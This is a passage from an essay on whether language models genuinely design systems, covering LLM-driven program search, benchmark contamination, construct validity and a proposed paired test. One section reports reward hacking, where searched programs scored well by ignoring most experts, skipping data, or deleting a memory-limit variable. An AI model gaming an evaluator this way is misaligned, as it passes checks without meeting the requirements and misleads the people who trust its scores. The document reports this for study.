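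The balance of an arrangement is the average load divided by the highest load, so perfect balance is 1. Loads of 10, 6, 5 and 3 have an average of 6 and a balance of 0.6. The load balancer also has to be fast because demand keeps changing.

The search started from a program that DeepSeek published. The program sorts the experts by load and puts each one on the least loaded GPU that has room. It achieved a balance of 0.66 but took 540 milliseconds because it handles the experts one at a time in slow Python code.

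Software called OpenEvolve then repeatedly prompted one of two small Gemini 2.5 models with the task and some earlier programs and their scores, and the model proposed a changed program. A 168-line simulator ran that program on records of changing demand and scored it equally on balance and speed. OpenEvolve stored the program and chose which stored programs to build on next, keeping some for their variety as well as their scores. The search ran for up to 300 rounds, took about five hours and cost less than $10.

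The first large gain came from replacing the loop with operations on whole arrays of numbers. The second was a zigzag. Suppose eight experts have loads from 8 down to 1 and there are four GPUs. The program deals out the first four from left to right and the next four from right to left:

| | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 | GPU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four experts | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Next four experts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
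| Total | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Once the experts are sorted, each one's position in the list determines where it goes, so the computer can place them all at once without comparing GPUs. The zigzag helped only after the programs used it at several stages of the task, and some early versions made the balance worse. The search also wasted many rounds on bad ideas about which experts to copy, such as copying the least used ones.

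The best program took 3.7 milliseconds and kept the same balance. A leading AI lab's own unpublished version, which the lab had shared with the researchers, took 19.6 milliseconds. The paper's text reports this as a fivefold speed-up, but its summary table lists it as twofold.

The lab's version also used a zigzag, but it was private, so the Gemini models had probably never seen it and exact recall is unlikely. But sports leagues use the same order, called a snake draft, when teams take turns choosing players, and replacing Python loops with array operations is standard advice. The program looks like a good combination of known procedures, which is what the middle position predicts.

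Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, repeated the work with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and three search programs. Their best load balancer took 1.51 milliseconds, thirteen times faster than the lab's. But ShinkaEvolve, the search program they credit with it, averaged 0.118 with one model and 0.120 with the other on the combined score, below the human design's 0.127. At least one of the six pairings of model and search program beat the human design on average in eight of the study's ten tasks, and none did in the other two.

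A database task shows how recall and design can be hard to tell apart. The models had to put transactions in an order that keeps them from waiting for one another. Starting from a random order, the search arrived at the best published method. The researchers say this was probably because the models had been trained on the paper about it. The researchers then let the program plan a whole batch in advance, a version of the task with no known published solution. The best program finished the work in 34 per cent less time than the published method in the October study and 60 per cent less in the December one. The comparison somewhat favours the program, since the published method has to decide quickly and with less information. The program's parts, such as trying each transaction in several positions and swapping pairs, are textbook techniques.

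### What the model, the search and people contributed

To find out how much of such a result comes from the model, researchers have to change one part of the set-up at a time. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) did this for programs that divide a 5G network's capacity among its users. Some users have a guaranteed speed. When a weak signal makes the guarantee impossible to meet, a good program gives the capacity to other users.

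Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, made the same number of proposals under three conditions. The researchers measured how far the best program closed the gap between a simple baseline and a reference program that could see the true state of the signal:

| Method | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Independent proposals, keeping the best | 16.3% |
| Revising earlier programs in the light of their scores | 32.1% |
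| The same, with a starting program from the researchers | 51.0% |

Feedback doubled the gain, and the researchers' starting program added another 19 percentage points. Even the first figure wasn't due to the model alone, because the simulator selected the best of many attempts.

They also ran a program from a simpler version of the task on real radio equipment. During a severe loss of signal, it gave users without a guarantee 229 megabits per second, compared with 158 under the best fixed division. This was a single run, but it shows that a design from a simulator can work outside it. People could also read and correct the programs. In one case, fixing a calibration error in one line cut missed targets from 79.9 to 2.2 per cent.

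Elaborate search may matter less with a stronger model. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave several methods $20 each to improve on nine mathematical problems. Repeatedly asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for programs and keeping the best did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model a random selection of its earlier working programs did at least as well on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the exact counts could easily change. Refining the search further seems to help little on some tasks. *AdaEvolve* (2026) reports that its search method beat older ones on all seven Berkeley tasks tested, but with GPT-5 the score for ordering transactions rose only from 4,329 to 4,348.

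The prompt can make a larger difference. On a problem about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve matched the best earlier result in three runs out of three with a prompt full of expert hints, and in one out of three without them. A hint also helped produce the Berkeley load balancer. Cheng and colleagues write that GPT-5 "rediscovered" a method that Alexander Hamilton proposed for dividing seats in Congress among the states. If three experts should get 5.2, 3.1 and 1.7 of ten copies, the method first gives them 5, 3 and 1, and the last copy goes to the third expert because 0.7 is the largest remainder. Applying this to GPUs is real transfer between distant fields. But they also report that the search had stalled until they added a hint about proportional allocation, so they deserve part of the credit.

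A hint can also lead the search to worse designs than it would find without one, as happened when the researchers suggested handling transactions in batches. Starting from a very good program sometimes limited the search too, because the models then made only small adjustments.

Models can also get ideas from the scientific literature. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compared a search in which the model relied on its own knowledge with one that also looked up published research. For predicting the properties of molecules, the model's own knowledge produced only a quarter of the improvement achieved with the literature, while for packing circles it produced about 90 per cent. How much published research helps evidently depends on whether the model's training already covered the useful methods.

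### Programs that exploit the test

People also write the evaluator, and a search will find programs that score well by exploiting its mistakes. One of the Berkeley load balancers scored well by giving no weight to 97 per cent of the experts. The researchers then added a rule requiring every expert to have at least one copy. In a task about sending data between clouds, a program cut costs by 90 per cent by not sending some of the data. In another task, the model deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and its program ignored the resulting error.

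Such programs score well without meeting the requirement that the score was meant to measure. If an evaluator for job queues counted only double charges, a queue that never charged anyone would get the best possible score. Each time researchers close a loophole, they add a requirement that the model had either missed or had no incentive to meet. Cheng and colleagues found that models exploited loopholes more often when they could rewrite the whole file than when they could edit only the part meant to change.

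A search can also select a design that scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues had models design "scaffolds", programs that call a language model several times to solve competition mathematics problems. The search tested each scaffold on the problems three times and kept the best. The selected scaffolds did much worse on new problems, where a simple majority vote over several answers beat them all.

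We should expect this when we pick the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose 100 scaffolds all have a true success rate of 60 per cent, and each gives 90 answers. The luckiest will score about 73 per cent, although it is no better than the rest. A high score from a search therefore means little until researchers retest the chosen design on new cases.

### New results from familiar methods

A new result is strong evidence against exact recall. The mathematical problems came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that combines language models with search. The Gemini 2.5 models couldn't have copied AlphaEvolve's results, because their training text ends several months before Google published them. Gideoni and colleagues still matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems with their simple method of showing the model earlier programs.

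But a result can be new to mathematics even if the program that found it uses no new ideas. In the circle problem, the goal is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A model can write a program that starts from a rough arrangement and calls a standard optimisation routine, and the computer then tries far more arrangements than any person could.

People's choices also limited what the search could find. In one problem, the uncertainty inequality, the goal is to find the lowest possible value of a certain quantity. AlphaEvolve and the simpler methods all lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first. AlphaEvolve also found better algorithms for multiplying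 matrices, and Gideoni and colleagues note that its developers sometimes helped there too by putting their own ideas into the code.

These results are hard to explain as exact recall or template filling, but they are consistent with models combining known procedures. They are weaker evidence that models understand systems in general, because people chose the problem, the form of the answer and how it was scored.

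In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues wrote that their approach worked best when the change affected only a small part of a system and when testing was reliable and took few resources. They expected more trouble with systems whose parts have to change together, partly because models struggled to work across many files. That limit has probably eased, since the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified has become too easy for the strongest models.

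A job queue would still be harder to improve this way than a load balancer. A small flaw in a load balancer makes it slightly slower, so almost every change produces a score that helps guide the search. But if the evaluator rejects any queue that can charge a customer twice, adding retries doesn't improve the score until the identifiers, the record of finished jobs and the payment company's check for repeats are all in place.

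## What capability evaluations can and cannot show, and how to build a test that separates the views

If a test rejects every unsafe job queue, a model can fail it hundreds of times even when its design is only one identifier away from working. But a single queue that survives every simulated crash proves that the model can produce one under those conditions. Gwern reminded GPT-3 users of this asymmetry in July 2020: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In most of the cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

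In Web of Lies, for example, a puzzle from the BIG-Bench collection, each person in a chain says whether the one before tells the truth or lies, and the model must work out whether the last person is truthful. Each liar reverses the answer, so a model that loses track of one person can only guess. When researchers asked Google's PaLM models for the answer directly, models of every size scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. When the prompt asked for reasoning steps first, scores rose with model size from about 45 per cent to nearly 100. The new prompt supplied a method but none of the answers, and the smallest model still failed. Fine-tuning has also brought back abilities that researchers had trained models to hide.

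The way a question is asked can also hide what a model knows. A tester can measure the probabilities that a model gives to "are" and "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote those words and ask the model which word should come next. Hu and Levy (2023) compared these two methods on six models, the newest a version of GPT-3.5, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. Direct measurement generally gave similar or better results, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. A model may therefore know how to build a queue even if it wrongly answers a question about its queue.

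### What 200 failures rule out

Suppose a model makes 200 attempts at a queue and none works. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of 200 failures is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 0.015.$$

If a model fails all 200 attempts at a task, the 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is 1.5 per cent, because at any higher rate the chance of 200 straight failures is less than 5 per cent. By the pass@k formula, a model with a 1.5 per cent success rate has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 further attempts.

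So 200 failures are compatible with a model that would probably succeed at least once in the next 100 attempts. The true success rate could also be zero, so the 78 per cent isn't a forecast. Someone who considered every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely before the test should now put the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts at 33 per cent.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

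- The attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the settings make a model repeat the same answer 200 times, that is one attempt.
- The prompt, tools and reasoning time stay the same. The limit doesn't apply to a better prompt, as Web of Lies shows.
- The grader never rejects a queue that works.
- All the attempts are at one task. One attempt at each of 200 tasks limits only the average rate.

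Reducing the upper limit on the model's success rate to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failures, and no number of failures reduces it to zero. A tester can conclude that the model doesn't design a working queue with a stated amount of effort, but not that it lacks the ability. The first conclusion is often all a buyer or regulator needs.

### Passing from memory, and failing with a correct answer

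Success can also mislead, most simply when the model has seen the answer. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software bugs from 12 public Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix. The original repairs are also public, and developers train models on public code, so a model may have seen the repairs in training.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for repairs to bugs that it didn't describe. If a programmer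 can pass the flawed problems only by luck or memory, skill alone could achieve at most about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that the setting had probably been added in a later version of the software. An experienced user of that software might also know this, and it would be useful in ordinary work, but in this test it gave away part of the answer.

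To look for memorised answers more widely, the company had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5 had access to the original fix, so a separate judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone. This proves that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many or how much their scores depended on memory.

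OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews, which found 27 and 34 per cent of the 731 public tasks broken. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so the broken tasks they passed must make up at least 8 to 14 per cent of the total. This is partly because weak tests accept incomplete repairs. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset, which would have exposed these flaws sooner.

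### How well contamination checks work

If the training text is public, testers can search it for the test questions. If it isn't, they have to look for signs that the model has seen them, such as an unusually high probability for the exact wording. Some models can recreate a benchmark's questions from its name, according to research cited in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025). But developers usually train on each text only once, which leaves faint traces. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) also notes that small changes in wording can change the result.

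A check that finds nothing raises the same problem as 200 failures. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable*, work out how much contamination a check could have missed. Suppose it gives each question a score, and questions that the model has seen score higher on average by $e$ standard deviations. With $m$ questions, the smallest contaminated share that the check will detect 80 per cent of the time is roughly

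$$\alpha_{\min}\approx\frac{2.49}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

if it may raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. With 500 questions and $e=0.5$, this is 22 per cent. If the model had seen one question in ten, the same check would detect it only about 30 per cent of the time. To estimate $e$, testers need examples that they know the model has and hasn't seen, which outsiders rarely have. The formula was also unreliable in the researchers' own experiments when it called for small samples. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 contamination checks gave the right answer.

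Searching for exact matches also misses texts that contain the same problem in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 per cent of its pretraining data. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, retrieved the texts closest to each test question, and had a language model judge whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. By this standard, they found a match for 76 per cent of the competition problems in CodeForces and for every short Python exercise in MBPP. The best standard filter removed 6.5 per cent of the matches for CodeForces and under 0.3 per cent for MBPP.

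The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose from 66 per cent to about 86 on both halves but stayed near chance on a related test, so they call the gain shallow. They acknowledge that a test the model can barely do is poorly suited to detecting transfer. When they repeated the experiment with MBPP, a programming test, accuracy rose by 7 points on the unseen half and by 12 on HumanEval, another programming test. This looks more like learning to program.

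Spiesberger and colleagues also count a text as a match if it poses a more general problem that the same method solves. By that standard, an article on unreliable radio links might contaminate a question about a queue behind a one-way link. On the combination view, models learn to design by reading such articles. For a test of design, it is therefore more useful to record how closely the nearest text matches each question than to label the question clean or contaminated.

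Hints and tools can also supply part of a successful design, as the hint about proportional allocation did for the Berkeley load balancer. A model that can run the simulator while it works gets information from every run. Hints and tools are acceptable if the question is what a company can build with the model, but every model in a comparison has to get the same ones.

### Whether a test measures design at all

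Even a test that no model has seen may measure something other than design ability. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks. About half came with evidence of construct validity, fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some flaws are easy to overlook, as with the AIME mathematics competition. It bans calculators, so its questions have convenient numbers, and a high score doesn't predict how well a model handles awkward ones.

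*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem with tests written for people. Such tests can be short because people misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways, and good questions reveal most of them. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can pass without the understanding that a pass would demonstrate in a person. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 gave correct definitions 94 per cent of the time for 32 concepts, such as a rhyme scheme or a dominated strategy in game theory. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that required them to produce or edit an example. Some students can also define a sonnet but not write one, so the contrast with people may be weaker than the paper suggests. But a model's correct explanation of message acknowledgements is not enough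 evidence that it can build a queue that uses them.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to measure construct validity from the scores themselves. The starting point is factor analysis, which psychologists use to study personality and intelligence:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ lists one model's scores on many tests, and $f$ lists its levels of a few hidden capabilities. $L$ records how strongly each test depends on each capability, and $e$ contains errors specific to each test. If design is a distinct capability, two design tests should depend strongly on the same entry in $f$, and a test of recall should depend on it less.

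Kearns applied this to 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of question from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench. The plain version produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation in the scores. An earlier study had called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns found that the dominant factor correlated with the number of parameters and argues that it mostly reflects model size. Kearns also proposes a new version, in which size influences each capability and scores rise along an S-shaped curve. Its two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 per cent.

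That result is weaker than it looks. A version with the S-shaped curve but no allowance for size split the variation almost identically, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, not the treatment of size. The new version predicted scores on a left-out task better than an older method did in 12 of 19 cases, but if the methods were equally good, this would happen by chance at least 18 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of its average advantage came from one task, and Kearns reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

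The leaderboard that supplied the scores also took the option letter with the highest probability as a model's answer, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning. Of the 19 tasks, Web of Lies had the weakest relationship with model size, although PaLM's scores on it had risen steeply with size when the models could write out their reasoning. A statistical analysis of scores can't correct for a prompt that kept every model from showing the ability.

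### A paired test for the job queue

A better test of design would compare each model with itself on two nearly identical tasks. In the first, the model designs the standard job queue. The second has the same description plus one constraint that changes the right design. Hu and Levy found that closely matched pairs revealed more about what models had learned than isolated judgements did. One pair could reflect a gap in a model's knowledge, so the test needs about 20. These are some possible constraints:

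| Added constraint | What has to change |
|---|---|
| Nothing can travel back from the workers to the queue | Send several copies of each job and state the remaining risk |
| The machines' clocks disagree by up to an hour | Measure each time limit on one machine, without comparing clocks |
| Every worker's disk is erased each night | Keep the record of finished jobs somewhere else |
| The payment company ignores identifiers and can't look up past charges | Say that no design can guarantee exactly one charge, and choose which error to risk |

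Longer descriptions might be harder for reasons unrelated to design. To check this, testers can add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about the colour of the machines. They should also ask each model a simple question about the constraint, such as whether a worker's message can reach the queue. Experienced engineers should attempt both versions, because the altered task may be harder for everyone.

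A simulator then runs each design without comparing it to a reference. Suppose the one-way link loses each copy of a job 10 per cent of the time, independently, and the specification allows 20 lost jobs in 10,000. Sending two copies of each job loses about 100 jobs in 10,000, and sending three loses about 10, so a run of that length will almost always tell the two designs apart. The standard design instead fails by keeping every unacknowledged job until it is full and stops accepting new ones.

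The simulator must accept any design that behaves correctly and penalise only what the specification forbids, or it will have the same flaws as SWE-bench Verified. If a program doesn't run because of a formatting error, the model should get another chance to submit it.

Next, testers search the training text for each altered task, as Spiesberger and colleagues did. If they find the same queue under the same constraint, they discard the task. Otherwise, they record whether the remedy appears in another field. For example, sending repeated copies appears in texts about radio. This search needs open training data and will still miss some documents. The judge in the Olmo study missed 30 per cent of the CodeForces matches in which the training text covered only a more general or partial version of the problem. For closed models, testers can only write the constraints privately and use them once.

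They also need to fix the elicitation effort in advance. They might choose the best prompt on separate practice tasks, allow a set amount of reasoning, withhold the simulator, and collect 200 attempts at each task. The model passes a task if at least half of its attempts work. If only a few work, the ability is latent in the effort-limited sense, and if none do, the 1.5 per cent limit applies. They should run new simulated crashes on any design chosen for its high score.

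Testers can also check whether the model can predict how its own design fails. They remove one safeguard from the queue, such as the record of finished jobs, and describe 20 sequences of crashes and delays, ten of which now cause a lost job or a double charge. Before the simulator runs, the model has to identify those ten and say what goes wrong in each. Guessing would identify about half of them. A model that has only copied a good design has no reason to do better, except on failures that manuals describe. A poor result would be weaker evidence than a good one, because a model may build a system correctly and still describe it badly.

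The last part of the test is a control model. Testers train two copies of an open model in the same way, except that they remove the documents explaining the remedies from one copy's training data. If the removal makes little difference on the altered tasks, the model didn't depend on those documents. A vintage model would be a stricter control, but existing ones are too weak to design even the standard queue.

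These are the predictions of the three views:

| Measurement | Prediction requires modelling systems | Models complete patterns | Models combine procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard queue | High | High | High |
| Altered queue, remedy documented in another field | Slightly lower | Low, mostly the standard design | Fairly high |
| Altered queue, no documented remedy found | Slightly lower again | Very low | Low |
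| Predicting failures of its own design | Good, including unfamiliar failures | Good only for failures in manuals | Good until many parts interact |
| Removing the remedy's documents | Small drop | Small drop from a low level | Large drop |

### How far a result should change someone's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one view over another. It is the probability of the result under the first view divided by its probability under the second. To calculate it, someone has to turn "high" and "low" into numbers before the test. The numbers here are invented, as are the results. They assume ten altered tasks with a remedy documented in another field and ten for which the search found none:

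| | Remedy documented elsewhere | No remedy found |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: modelling systems | 80% | 70% |
| Forecast: completing patterns | 20% | 10% |
| Forecast: combining procedures | 70% | 20% |
| Result | 7 of 10 passed | 4 of 10 passed |

For combining procedures against modelling systems, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.7^7\times0.3^3}{0.8^7\times0.2^3}\times\frac{0.2^4\times0.8^6}{0.7^4\times0.3^6}\approx1.3\times2.4\approx3.2.$$

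The likelihood of the results under each view is the product of its forecast success rate for every pass and one minus that rate for every failure. Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods gives the updated odds. Someone who had thought the modelling view twice as likely as the combination view would now favour the combination view by 1.6 to 1, a modest change for 20 carefully built tasks. Four passes out of ten is well above the combination view's forecast and well below the modelling view's, so neither forecast was very accurate.

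The ratio against the pattern-completion view is about 2,700, but it depends on the forecasts attributed to that view. A sceptic who allowed for long written reasoning might have forecast 40 and 30 per cent. The ratio would then have been only 2.8, and the sceptical view would have done slightly better than the modelling view. People who choose their forecasts after seeing the result can make their view fit almost any outcome, so each side should write down its own numbers before the test.

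The calculation also treats the 20 tasks as independent. If several constraints depend on the same idea, a model that has the idea will pass them all. If the 20 tasks were only as informative as 10 independent ones, the ratio of 3.2 would shrink to its square root, about 1.8.

The control model could move belief further. Suppose the copy trained without the remedy documents passes three of the ten tasks that the full model had mostly passed. The combination view forecast 20 per cent for tasks without a documented remedy, and the modelling view forecast 70 per cent. The ratio is

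$$\frac{0.2^3\times0.8^7}{0.7^3\times0.3^7}\approx22,$$

about seven times as strong as the first result. But Zhao's experiments with random seeds suggest that two copies can differ by luck alone, so the testers would need several copies of each kind before relying on it.

### What behaviour leaves open

If two models produce the same designs on every task, a behavioural test gives them the same score, even if one simulates crashes internally and the other has stored an enormous number of cases. Testing with new constraints makes storage a less plausible explanation, because the stored cases would have to cover more and more, but no finite set of tasks rules it out. Probing and editing a model's internal activity can provide evidence about whether it simulates crashes or relies on stored cases.

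A finished model's outputs also can't show which stage of training produced the ability. A queue looks the same whether the model learned to check for crashes from articles or from graded practice, so the two can only be distinguished by comparing models that were trained differently. Nor does a working queue show whether the model understood the shop owner, if understanding means grasping what a speaker intends, as Bender and Koller define it. A designer could satisfy her written specification without knowing what she meant by it.
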